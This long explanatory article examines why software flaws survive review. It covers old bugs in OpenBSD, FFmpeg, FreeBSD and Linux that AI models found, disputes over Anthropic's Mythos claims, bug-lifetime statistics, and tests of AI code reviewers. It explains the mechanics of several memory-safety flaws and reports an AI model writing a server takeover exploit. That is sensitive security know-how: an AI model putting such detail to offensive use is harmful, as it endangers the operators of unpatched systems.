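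Neglect probably explains why so many vulnerabilities had piled up by 2014. It explains the five newer flaws much less well, because each should have had two approvals from a team that knew how dangerous an unchecked length could be. These flaws show that two approvals from experienced developers can't guarantee that someone has checked every length an attacker controls. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes those reviewers stopped, so we can't conclude that the new rules failed.

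## Flaws that stayed for decades: OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel

The oldest flaws that OpenSSL fixed in January 2026 had been in released code for at least eleven years. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported flaws that had lasted 16, 17 and 27 years in other widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company's researchers found them with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Developers had already fixed the flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), so the researchers could publish the details.

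### OpenBSD: one number on both sides of a range

TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge them. At first a receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run of bytes from the start. If it had bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, it could acknowledge only the first ten, and the sender would resend everything after byte 10. Selective acknowledgement, proposed in October 1996, lets the receiver report the later range too. OpenBSD, which is known for its security, added it in 1998.

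OpenBSD keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes that it has sent but the other computer hasn't acknowledged. When an acknowledgement for a range arrives, the code does two things:

- It goes through the list, shrinking or deleting any holes that the range covers.
- If the range starts above the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a new gap below it, so the code adds a new hole to the end of the list.

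Before doing this, the code checked that the end of the range lay within the data it had sent, but it didn't check the start. The omission is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The code attaches each new hole to one already in the list, so it would fail if a single acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also required adding another. This would require the range to start at or below the start of the hole and also above the highest acknowledged byte. That looks impossible, because the hole lies below the highest acknowledged byte.

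It becomes possible because of how OpenBSD compares the numbers. They have 32 bits, so they run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then start again at 0. Byte 5 may therefore come after byte 4,294,967,290. To allow for this, OpenBSD subtracts one number from the other and looks at the sign of the result:

`(int)(a - b) < 0`

If this is true, a comes before b. The `(int)` subtracts 2^32 from any result of 2^31 or more, which makes it negative. For 5 and 4,294,967,290 the result is 11, so the rule correctly places byte 5 later. The rule works as long as the two numbers are less than 2^31 apart, as real ones always are. But the missing check lets an attacker choose a start that is much further away.

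Suppose the only hole covers bytes 1000 to 1199 and the highest acknowledged byte is 2000. The attacker acknowledges a range that starts at 2^31 + 1500 and ends at 1300. The end is within the data sent, so the range passes the check.

| The start compared with | Result of the subtraction | Result with its sign | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The start of the hole, 1000** | 2^31 + 500 | −2,147,483,148 | The range starts before the hole |
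| **The highest acknowledged byte, 2000** | 2^31 − 500 | 2,147,483,148 | The range starts after byte 2000 |

A clock face works the same way. From 1 o'clock, the shorter way to 8 is five hours back, and from 3 o'clock it is five hours forward. Anyone who always took the shorter way would place 8 both before 1 and after 3.

OpenBSD therefore deletes the hole and then tries to attach a new one to an empty list. It writes to an invalid address, and the machine crashes. An attacker could repeatedly trigger this crash over the internet on any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

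A reader could reasonably approve each part of this code. The missing check seems harmless, the comparison is right for every real pair of numbers, and the code that adds a hole fails only in a case that seems contradictory. To see the flaw, a reader has to doubt all three at once. Random testing would probably miss it too, because in the example only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starts satisfy both conditions.

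A reviewer who followed Wheeler's proposed rule of looking for a check on every value from outside would have noticed that nothing checked the start of the range, without needing to work out what could go wrong. But the code's author could have replied that the check was unnecessary, and the reviewer would have had trouble proving otherwise.

### FFmpeg: a slice with the number for "none"

FFmpeg reads and writes video files, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. In H.264 video, each frame consists of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, grouped into runs called slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of the slice number at each block position.

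Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so the largest number it can hold is 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535 to mark each position as not yet belonging to a slice. The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never comes close to 65,535.

An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. With one block per slice, the frame measures 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. If a block in the last slice is at the edge of the frame, it has no neighbor on that side, and the table entry for the missing neighbor still holds 65,535. This matches the block's own slice number, so FFmpeg treats the neighbor as real, writes outside the memory it should use, and crashes. Carlini and colleagues don't rate the flaw as critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would find it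 hard to do more than crash the program.

FFmpeg began using 65,535 as a marker in 2003, when it first supported H.264. This became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganized the code. To catch it then, a reviewer would have needed to know what the marker meant, remember that the counter was wider than the table, and ask how many slices a malicious file might contain. A reviewer could have noticed the clash in the original code, but it did no damage in 2003. As with many of the defects that Chromium OS reviewers missed, the whole problem wasn't visible in a single change.

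Anthropic states that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Running a line exposes a mistake only if the data has a value that makes the line fail, and here only one slice number did. The fuzzer afl searches for inputs that take new paths through the code, but that wouldn't lead it toward a frame with 65,536 slices, since the code follows much the same path for the 60,000th slice as for the 600th.

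### About a thousand runs for under $20,000

The researchers put each program and its source code on an isolated system and gave Mythos Preview a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and add debugging commands to test its guesses. Each run concentrated on a different file so that the runs wouldn't all report the same flaw. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting, giving the highest rating to code that handles logins or data from the internet. A final run judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

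The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the selective acknowledgement flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

This is very cheap compared with human inspection. If an inspector's time costs $100 an hour, $20,000 pays for 200 hours of work. At Fagan's rates, a team of four sharing those hours would inspect about 3,400 lines, a tiny part of an operating system.

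Niels Provos wrote the OpenBSD code while he was a doctoral student at the University of Michigan. When he heard about the flaw, he checked and found that the mistake was his. "Who knows then the last time a human even looked at it," he said in a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. He thought most hackers wouldn't have tried code that old because they would assume others had already searched it.

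The model had instructions to look for a vulnerability, like the prompted reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. That can't explain its whole advantage, because many people must have searched OpenBSD for security problems over 27 years, even if few of them read this file.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in making them look capable. Carlini and colleagues also chose interesting flaws to describe, which may not be typical of what the model found. They claimed to have thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but outsiders couldn't check this because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. As a partial safeguard, they published digital fingerprints of some of the reports so that they could later prove they had the documents in April. Hired experts had reviewed 198 reports by hand and given 89% of them the same severity rating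 as the model.

Critics focused on the 17-year-old flaw, which was in another operating system, FreeBSD. The FreeBSD code that checks who is requesting shared files copied part of the request into a 128-byte area of memory, starting at byte 32. That left room for 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed 400, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes too many. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found this flaw and wrote an attack that took complete control of the server, with no human help after the initial prompt.

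flyingpenguin's blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) disputes that this was a discovery. It says that FreeBSD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) both took the code from a version written at the University of Michigan in 2000. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, but FreeBSD adopted the unfixed code in 2008. According to the post, MIT's fix was in the model's training data, so the model merely retrieved it.

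The post also reports two emails from Carlini. He confirmed that he had found the flaw with Mythos Preview and explained that he had pointed his existing setup for searching Linux at FreeBSD. Within that setup, the model found the flaw and wrote the attack by itself. He added that Anthropic had presented the flaw as an example of writing an attack, not of finding a vulnerability. The post reports no answer from him about the 2007 fix.

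Having the fix in its training data wouldn't prove that the model memorized or used it, and the objection doesn't apply to the OpenBSD or FFmpeg flaws. If the history is correct, the human failure looks worse, because a public fix for the same mistake existed before FreeBSD adopted the code and nobody applied it to FreeBSD for over 17 years.

Another objection is that much smaller models can find the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests by AISLE, the company that reported the twelve OpenSSL flaws. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty FreeBSD function with some explanation of where its data came from, and all eight found the overflow. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight explained it fully, another came close, and a third classified the code as robust.

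Fort acknowledges that he had already isolated the relevant code, so the models didn't have to find it in a large program. At a reader's suggestion, he also gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one recognized every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a vulnerability every time. If a model reports a flaw in both versions, its correct report on the flawed version is weak evidence that it can tell vulnerable code from fixed code.

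Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much isolating the faulty function mattered. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five models either the whole file or only that function, with eight attempts at each. For the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading commercial models it tested named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 24 attempts when given the whole file, and identified the flaw in all 24 when given only the function.

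The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult for the models. When given the whole file, the five models identified the right function as their main finding in only one of 40 attempts, and the explanation in that attempt was incomplete. When given only the function, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each explained the whole flaw once in eight tries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* argues that people cited AISLE's result as evidence for far more than it showed, and Semgrep's figures support this. But eight attempts are too few to rule out that these models would find the flaw in a search as large as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which had about a thousand runs. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail all eight attempts in about 6% of such tests.

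Two later reports claim that models found the flaws without a person first isolating the relevant code. AISLE's *System Over Model* states that its scanning program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with small models. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that older and openly available models reproduced Anthropic's findings, using software that organized the search. Like Boeck's rediscovery of Heartbleed, both tests came after the flaws were public, so their designers knew what a successful search should find.

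These objections weaken the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws, but not the claims that the flaws were real and that people had missed them for so long. A contributor to the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos* was more surprised that human researchers had missed the flaws than that an AI model had found them.

### How long bugs last in the Linux kernel

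Three flaws chosen for their interest can't show how long defects usually last. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured this for many more bugs in the Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system. When kernel developers fix a bug, they can add a tag that identifies the change that introduced it. Qu used these tags to pair fixes with the changes that introduced the bugs, and calculated the time between the two changes in each of 125,183 pairs.

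The lifetimes averaged 2.1 years, and half were shorter than 0.7 years. Most of these bugs weren't known vulnerabilities. Only 158 of the records had a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public list of vulnerabilities.

One way to read these figures is to compare them with a simple model. Suppose every bug has the same chance of being found in any given year, however long it has already lasted. If the mean lifetime is m years, the share of bugs that last at least t years is

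e^(−t/m)

With a mean of 2.1 years, the model and Qu's data compare like this:

| | Same chance every year | Qu's data |
|---|---|---|
| **Found within a year** | 38% | 57% |
| **Lasted at least 5 years** | 9% | 13.5% |
| **Lasted at least 10 years** | 0.9% | 4.2% |

Developers found more bugs early than the model predicts, but almost five times as many as predicted lasted ten years. Of the bugs that had lasted five years, 31% lasted another five, compared with 9% in the model. A bug that has already lasted a long time is therefore likely to last much longer than a new one. Either some bugs are harder to find from the start, or people look less at code as it ages.

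By the same formula, if the mean lifetime is four years, about 12 in every 10,000 defects would last at least 27 years. Software that has had tens of thousands of defects could then have a few dozen that old by chance alone. With Qu's mean of 2.1 years, the share falls to about three in a million.

Security flaws may last longer than ordinary bugs, since many of them cause no failure that users could report. In *The Scrutiny Gradient*, a self-published draft, Bommarito (2026) examined security fixes in 22 projects that make up the base of a Linux system and found a median of 4.7 years before a fix. If the chance of discovery were constant, that median would imply that about 2% of the flaws lasted at least 27 years.

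Estimates of the share of defects expected to last 27 years range from three in a million to one in fifty, depending on which bugs the researchers counted and what they assumed about how bugs are found. The age of one flaw is poor evidence of how well people reviewed the code around it.

### Why lifetimes are hard to interpret

A study of bug lifetimes can count only the bugs that someone has found. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, while those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years. Qu explains that much of this difference is an artifact of when the data ends. A bug from 2022 could not have lasted ten years by January 2026, and any that will last that long aren't in the data yet.

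Qu considers it fairer to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. She attributes the improvement to better automated testing and more people reviewing code. But developers probably found and fixed many of 2010's bugs within a year without adding the tag. Qu has only 1,033 bugs from 2010, compared with 11,334 from 2018, and over the whole period only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix have a usable tag.

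The records also limit the maximum age they can show for a bug. The kernel's current change history begins in April 2005, 20.7 years before Qu collected the data in January 2026. The oldest bug in the data is 20.7 years old, so it was in the code when the records began and may be older. The data couldn't show the true age of a flaw from 1998, like the one in OpenBSD.

How people look for bugs also affects the average. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, November 2026) describes a search of the kernel by Microsoft researchers that led to 59 bug reports, 38 of which had resulted in accepted fixes, and 33 CVEs. The researchers also showed eight ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. Their tool, MDASH, uses more than 100 specialized AI agents to look for, debate and try to prove vulnerabilities, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026).

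The bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were over 20, as ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports. One researcher and an intern did the work in three months and covered only some parts of the kernel. This average is about four times Qu's figure, but the two don't conflict, because long-lived bugs make up a larger share of the bugs present on any one day than of the bugs developers introduce.

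An invented program makes this clearer. Each year, its developers add 90 bugs that last one year and 10 that last 20 years:

| | Added per year | Lifetime | Present on any day | Average age that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-lived bugs** | 90 | 1 year | 90 | 0.5 years |
| **Long-lived bugs** | 10 | 20 years | 200 | 10 years |
| **All bugs** | 100 | 2.9 years on average | 290 | 7 years |

If a search found every bug in this program, their average age would be seven years, although the average bug lasts less than three. Microsoft's high average could come from the same effect, even if bugs aren't lasting any longer than they used to. The researchers may also have chosen parts of the kernel with unusually old code.

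Qu's data shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. Bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for the whole period, because the 2025 fixes included a backlog of very old bugs. For networking code, the average was 5.2 years in 2025 and 2.9 years for the whole period.

The search for old bugs has since grown. Through much of the 6.x series, each kernel release fixed about 500 vulnerabilities with a CVE, but version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). The article attributes the rise mainly to people using AI tools to search the kernel's 40 million lines. Many of the findings were minor, and some were false alarms. If the searches reach more of the old code, the average age of fixed bugs will probably rise for a while, even as the kernel gets safer.

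### Rarely read or hard to see

A flaw may go unfound for a long time because few people read the code or because nearly every reader would overlook it, and its age alone doesn't show which.

If a careful reader has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw, the flaw has about a 3% chance of surviving five readings. When a flaw that easy to notice is still there after 20 years, very few people have probably read that code carefully. A flaw that a reader has a 1% chance of noticing survives five readings 95% of the time, so we can infer very little from its survival about how many people have read the code.

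The FreeBSD flaw seems to be the easy kind. The results from AISLE and Semgrep suggest that the buffer and the faulty length check are simple to compare once someone is looking at the right function. We can't infer from an AI model's success how often people would see the flaw, but unchecked lengths are among the best-known mistakes in C, and a security expert who studied this function would have had a good chance of finding it. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that AI models can search even the files that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

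A flaw in NGINX, software that runs many websites, also seems to have lasted more because of neglect than because it was hard to find. ITPro reports that it had been there since version 1.9.5 in 2015 and could let an attacker run code on a server or crash it. NGINX's owner, F5, rated it 9.2 out of 10 for severity, although an attack would be difficult. The AI tool Xint identified it first, and several research teams, including those at Rapid7 and Wiz, found it independently. Nobody had reported it in the previous decade, so the search for flaws had probably changed more than the difficulty of finding this one. ITPro also mentions a flaw in the programming language PHP that had lasted almost 15 years.

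The OpenBSD flaw was old and hard to spot. Some AI models missed it even when given only the function that contained it, and most of those that noticed part of the problem didn't explain all of it. Provos's remark suggests that people seldom read the code.

FFmpeg is a better example of a flaw that went unnoticed despite a lot of attention. Carlini and colleagues call FFmpeg one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world. But much of that testing was fuzzing, and nobody knows how many people read the slice table code with security in mind.

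Some of the old kernel bugs were hard to find by either method. In 2006, a developer fixed a fault that could freeze part of the kernel's network code, but the fix introduced another bug. The kernel counts how many parts of the program are using a piece of memory and releases it when the count reaches zero. In one rare case, the new code added to the count twice but subtracted only once, so the kernel never released the memory. The bug lasted 19 years. The developer who fixed it in 2025 could reproduce it by running a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

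A developer who notices a flaw may not see how far it extends. In 2024, a kernel developer found that the code for filtering network traffic didn't check whether certain lengths added up correctly. He couldn't make the program crash but added a check anyway. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check. A reviewer who notices a missing check that looks harmless, as someone might have in OpenBSD, can have trouble working out what else depends on it.

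Qu's figures suggest that both explanations matter across the kernel as a whole:

| By kind of bug | Average lifetime | By part of the kernel | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing conflict between parts running at once** | 5.1 years | **CAN, a network used in vehicles** | 4.2 years |
| **Number too large for its space** | 3.9 years | **SCTP, a little-used network protocol** | 4.0 years |
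| **Memory used after its release** | 3.2 years | **Graphics** | 1.4 years |
| **Use of an address that points nowhere** | 2.2 years | **BPF, which runs small programs in the kernel** | 1.1 years |

Timing conflicts unsurprisingly last longest, since they may appear only once in a million runs. Bug lifetimes differ at least as much between parts of the kernel as between kinds of bug. Qu suggests that CAN and SCTP get less testing because they are niche protocols, while graphics and BPF have dedicated fuzzing. The comparison between parts is imperfect because some contain more of the difficult kinds of bug, and recently written code can't contain old bugs. It is also better evidence about testing than about reading, since there is no record of how often anyone read each part.

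The person most likely to find mistakes in old code may also no longer work on it. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a follow-up to Qu's analysis, reports that the developer who introduced a kernel bug also fixed it in 29.7% of cases. Once that developer moves on, as Provos did, someone else has to learn the code before they can review it well.

Linux's maintainers have started to remove some code that few people use or read. In April 2026, one of them proposed deleting almost 28,000 lines of drivers for decades-old network hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that these drivers, which hardly anyone used, had needed little work until AI tools and fuzzers began to find defects that the maintainers had to investigate.

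## AI systems as code reviewers

An AI system found the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg after people had missed them for decades. Nobody knows what other defects that code contained, so these finds don't show what share of defects the system catches. To measure an AI reviewer's catch rate, researchers need code with defects they already know about.

### Twenty-one known logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such a test for logic bugs, which break a program's own rules. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers used 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression software zstd (three) and Brotli (one).

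The model received the code from before the fix. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. The researchers then compared how the old and fixed versions handled those inputs. If the bug had been the photo-sharing service's missing ownership check, a stranger's request to edit a caption would have succeeded in the old version and failed in the fixed one, and that difference would have counted as a rediscovery. This method can detect bugs that don't cause a crash, but it works only for bugs that someone has already fixed.

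The researchers tried four methods with Claude Mythos 5:

- In code review, the model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and tested its guesses.
- In an informal proof, it tried to argue that the code was correct and looked for a step that failed.
- In fuzzing, it helped a fuzzer generate inputs.
- In symbolic execution, it worked with software that treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values lead down each path through the program.

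They ran each method with only the source code, and again after telling the model which rule the code broke.

| Method | Bugs found from the source code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Code review** | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| **Informal proof** | 8 | 21 |
| **Fuzzing** | 0 | 1 |
| **Symbolic execution** | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the software |

When given the rule, the model nearly always found an input that broke it. Without the rule, it missed about half of the bugs, and the researchers say that forming a suspicion from source code alone is still a challenge. In experiments, people also found more flaws when they were told to look for security problems, but Anthropic's hint was much more specific because it narrowed the search to one rule.

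The Vagabond Research blog post *The Bug That Shipped* reports a similar gap. When five AI models reviewed code they had written, they noticed a serious problem 13% of the time. When the blogger asked what could break in production, the models noticed it every time. However, one of the questions was what would happen if 1,000 clients called the program at once, which nearly gives the answer away.

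The score of 11 out of 21 isn't comparable to the 50% that Basili and Selby's participants averaged, although the two are close. Anthropic didn't ask people to look for the same 21 bugs, so the test can't show whether the model is better or worse than a human reviewer. Anthropic also designed the test and ran it on its own models. The scoring ignores false alarms, so a run with one useful input and 999 useless ones would count as a success.

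### Bugs the models may have remembered

Anthropic repeated the code review test, without the hint, on nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have an unfair advantage, because their training data could include descriptions of the bugs and their fixes.

To check for this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. They also asked about invented bugs, to see how often a model would falsely claim to remember one. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs published by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 published afterwards. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none.

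No model recalled nine of the bugs, so those nine give a fairer comparison:

| Model | Found among the 9 bugs that no model recalled | Found among the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0 | 1 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 1 | 4 |
| **Claude Mythos 5.2** | 5 (56%) | 10 (83%) |

Memory may have helped Mythos 5.2 with the other 12 bugs, but those bugs were probably also easier, because Opus 4.5 did better on them too without recalling any. Of the nine, Opus 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. This suggests that the newer model is better at finding bugs, although nine bugs are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

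### What else was in the code

The test found 316 other bugs in the same old versions. Maintainers, the developers responsible for a project, had already fixed or knew about 189 of them. Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127.

If the 316 were a fair sample of all the bugs in those versions, the projects would have found about 60% of their bugs by the time of the test. The true share could be lower, because people and AI systems are both more likely to find easy bugs. It could also be higher, because an AI model decided which of the 316 were real, and any it wrongly accepted would tend to be among the 127 that nobody else had reported.

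Anthropic then used code review on current software and found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let a chip run unverified firmware. It also found a way for a Mac user to gain full control of the machine. Using informal proofs, it found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether BPF programs can run safely in the kernel. Bugs in BPF code had an average lifetime of only 1.1 years in Qu's data, so code can still contain many undiscovered bugs even if its known bugs were short-lived.

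### Reviewing one change at a time

Most human reviewers see one change rather than a whole program. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes went in and missed the other half, which were found later.

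Each AI reviewer received the change, its description and the project as it was at the time, without being told that there was a bug. The reviewer ranked its findings by severity, and a panel of three AI models judged whether any of the top five described the known bug. When people checked 40 of these judgments, they almost always agreed with the panel.

The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught in review and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier.

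If human reviewers catch half of the bugs in a project's changes, an AI reviewer that found 64.2% of the rest, as in the test, would reduce the share that gets through from 50% to about 18%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the test includes only bugs that someone eventually noticed, and unnoticed bugs are likely to be harder to find. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training.

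Yang and colleagues checked whether AI reviewers scored well because they had seen the code in training. They used 800 changes from a company's private code, which could not have been in the training data, and scores fell by as much as 25.5%. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the bugs, more of which depended on code outside the change.

The AI reviewers did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs that required understanding distant code. Human reviewers of Chromium OS had the same weaknesses. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer may therefore miss many of the same defects, and together they would then catch fewer than if their misses were independent.

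Human reviewers of Chromium OS were much more likely to catch security defects in bug fixes than in other kinds of change, while AI reviewers were less likely to find bugs in bug fixes than in other changes. The studies cover different projects and kinds of defect, so the contrast is only suggestive.

AI reviewers also made mistakes that a careful person could avoid. Some relied on a misleading comment or description of the change instead of checking what the code did. The Opus 5 reviewer ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps, although running the program would often show whether a suspected defect was real. Instructions that encouraged reviewers to explore more raised the catch rate by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more.

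### Why rare defects produce false alarms

Neither test measured how many of the reports were wrong. False alarms waste developers' time because they have to study the code to find that the reported defect isn't there. Even if an AI reviewer is rarely wrong about the code it examines, most of its reports can be false alarms if defects are rare.

Let d be the share of functions that contain a defect, c the share of those that the reviewer flags, and f the share of sound functions that it flags by mistake. The share of its reports that are correct is

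c × d / (c × d + f × (1 − d))

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty functions and 1% of sound ones in a program of 10,000 functions:

| Faulty functions | Correct reports | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| **100** | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| **10** | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three cases, but in the cleanest program a developer would have to read about 13 reports to find one real defect. Widely used, well-tested software should most resemble the cleanest program.

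An AI system can avoid most false alarms by demonstrating the bugs it suspects. For a memory-safety error, it can write an input meant to trigger the error and run the program with AddressSanitizer. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs they found this way with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent to Mozilla were real. Logic bugs seldom produce such a clear signal, because someone still has to decide what the program should allow, such as whether a stranger should be able to edit a caption.

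### People who check the reports

Anthropic's contractors agreed with Claude Mythos Preview's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it on 98%. The 89% is Anthropic's best-known accuracy figure, but it doesn't measure how often the model raised false alarms. Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that claims of thousands of severe flaws rested on those 198 reviews. The 198 also weren't a fair sample, because the researchers had chosen the most severe findings for human checking.

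By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that 1,726 of those reviewed, or 90.8%, were real. But the 1,900 probably weren't a random sample, so the rate for the other 21,119 could be much lower.

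The model's severity ratings were less accurate this time. Of 27 vulnerabilities with a CVE number, the model rated 13 too high and one too low. Only one of its eight Critical ratings was upheld. In one case, an attack on the program Temporal Server required a privileged internal credential, so its maintainers rated the flaw Low. The maintainers knew how people set up and use the software, which is hard to learn from source code. Anthropic's contractors may have agreed with the model more often because they also lacked this knowledge.

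Maintainers' experiences vary widely. Anthropic acknowledges that reports of bugs invented by AI models increasingly burden open-source developers. The Czech site Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* reports that the AI model Mythos found only one security flaw, a minor one, in the file transfer program curl, and that curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, called the excitement about the model mostly marketing.

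The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, had almost the opposite experience. Writing as pancake (2026) in *Myths in R2Land*, he describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email, each with a way to reproduce the bug. He noticed no false alarms. He had already used fuzzing and static analysis on the program's million lines of code and fixed the bugs that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year. The difference between one flaw in one project and 372 in another suggests that the results depend heavily on how much work has already gone into the code, and probably also on the project's size and the version of the tool.

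Correct bug reports also create work for maintainers. Radare2 is mainly one person's hobby, and its security rules call for a fix within 24 hours. Techzine reports that developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had disclosed, and that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Well-funded companies can also fall behind. A ProPublica investigation on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page reports that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026, and that it found bugs faster than the company could patch them.

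### Unit 42's 14,090 findings

Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* describes NOVA, an AI system from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. NOVA read 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities, of which only 85 matched anything in public records.

About 92% of the findings were defects that fuzzers rarely detect, such as missing permission checks. If most are real, they are consistent with the Chromium OS records, in which reviewers missed most access-control defects. Such flaws may be common because fuzzing has helped remove many bugs that cause crashes but few of this kind.

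Outsiders can't confirm any of this because Unit 42 hasn't named an affected project, published a CVE number or said when it reported the flaws. NOVA's own checks confirmed the findings, and Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

The total is also a poor measure of a typical project, because over half of the findings came from groups that together had fewer than a hundred projects. Some findings may also share a cause. NOVA reported 1,280 flaws in packages that other programs use, and 4,141 cases in which a program could reach such a flaw. One repair to a package could resolve several of those cases.

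### People reviewing with an AI system's help

If AI reviewers find more bugs but also raise false alarms, a person who checks their comments might get better results than either alone. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code.

In a test of CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code, contractors inserted subtle bugs into short programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the programs. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each and could run the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training. The researchers thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they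 sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

McAleese and colleagues chose bugs in a way that should have favored the human reviewers, because the contractors who inserted the bugs were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries. But the reviewers were contractors looking at unfamiliar code, and the researchers accept that some people could surely outperform the models.

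In the assisted reviews, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments, which they often deleted and less often added to. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mostly by removing false alarms rather than finding bugs the model had missed.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers who were given an AI review mostly kept to the places it mentioned. The review increased the number of minor problems they reported but not the number of serious ones, and it saved no time. This is the best experimental evidence that people rely too much on such tools, but the reviews came from GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

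A better AI reviewer would make more useful comments, but it could also make people less likely to look for bugs elsewhere in the code. Based on the figures from Yang and colleagues' test, a person who independently catches half of the bugs and an AI reviewer would together catch about 82%. If the person only checks the AI reviewer's comments, the pair can catch at most the 72% that the AI reviewer catches alone.

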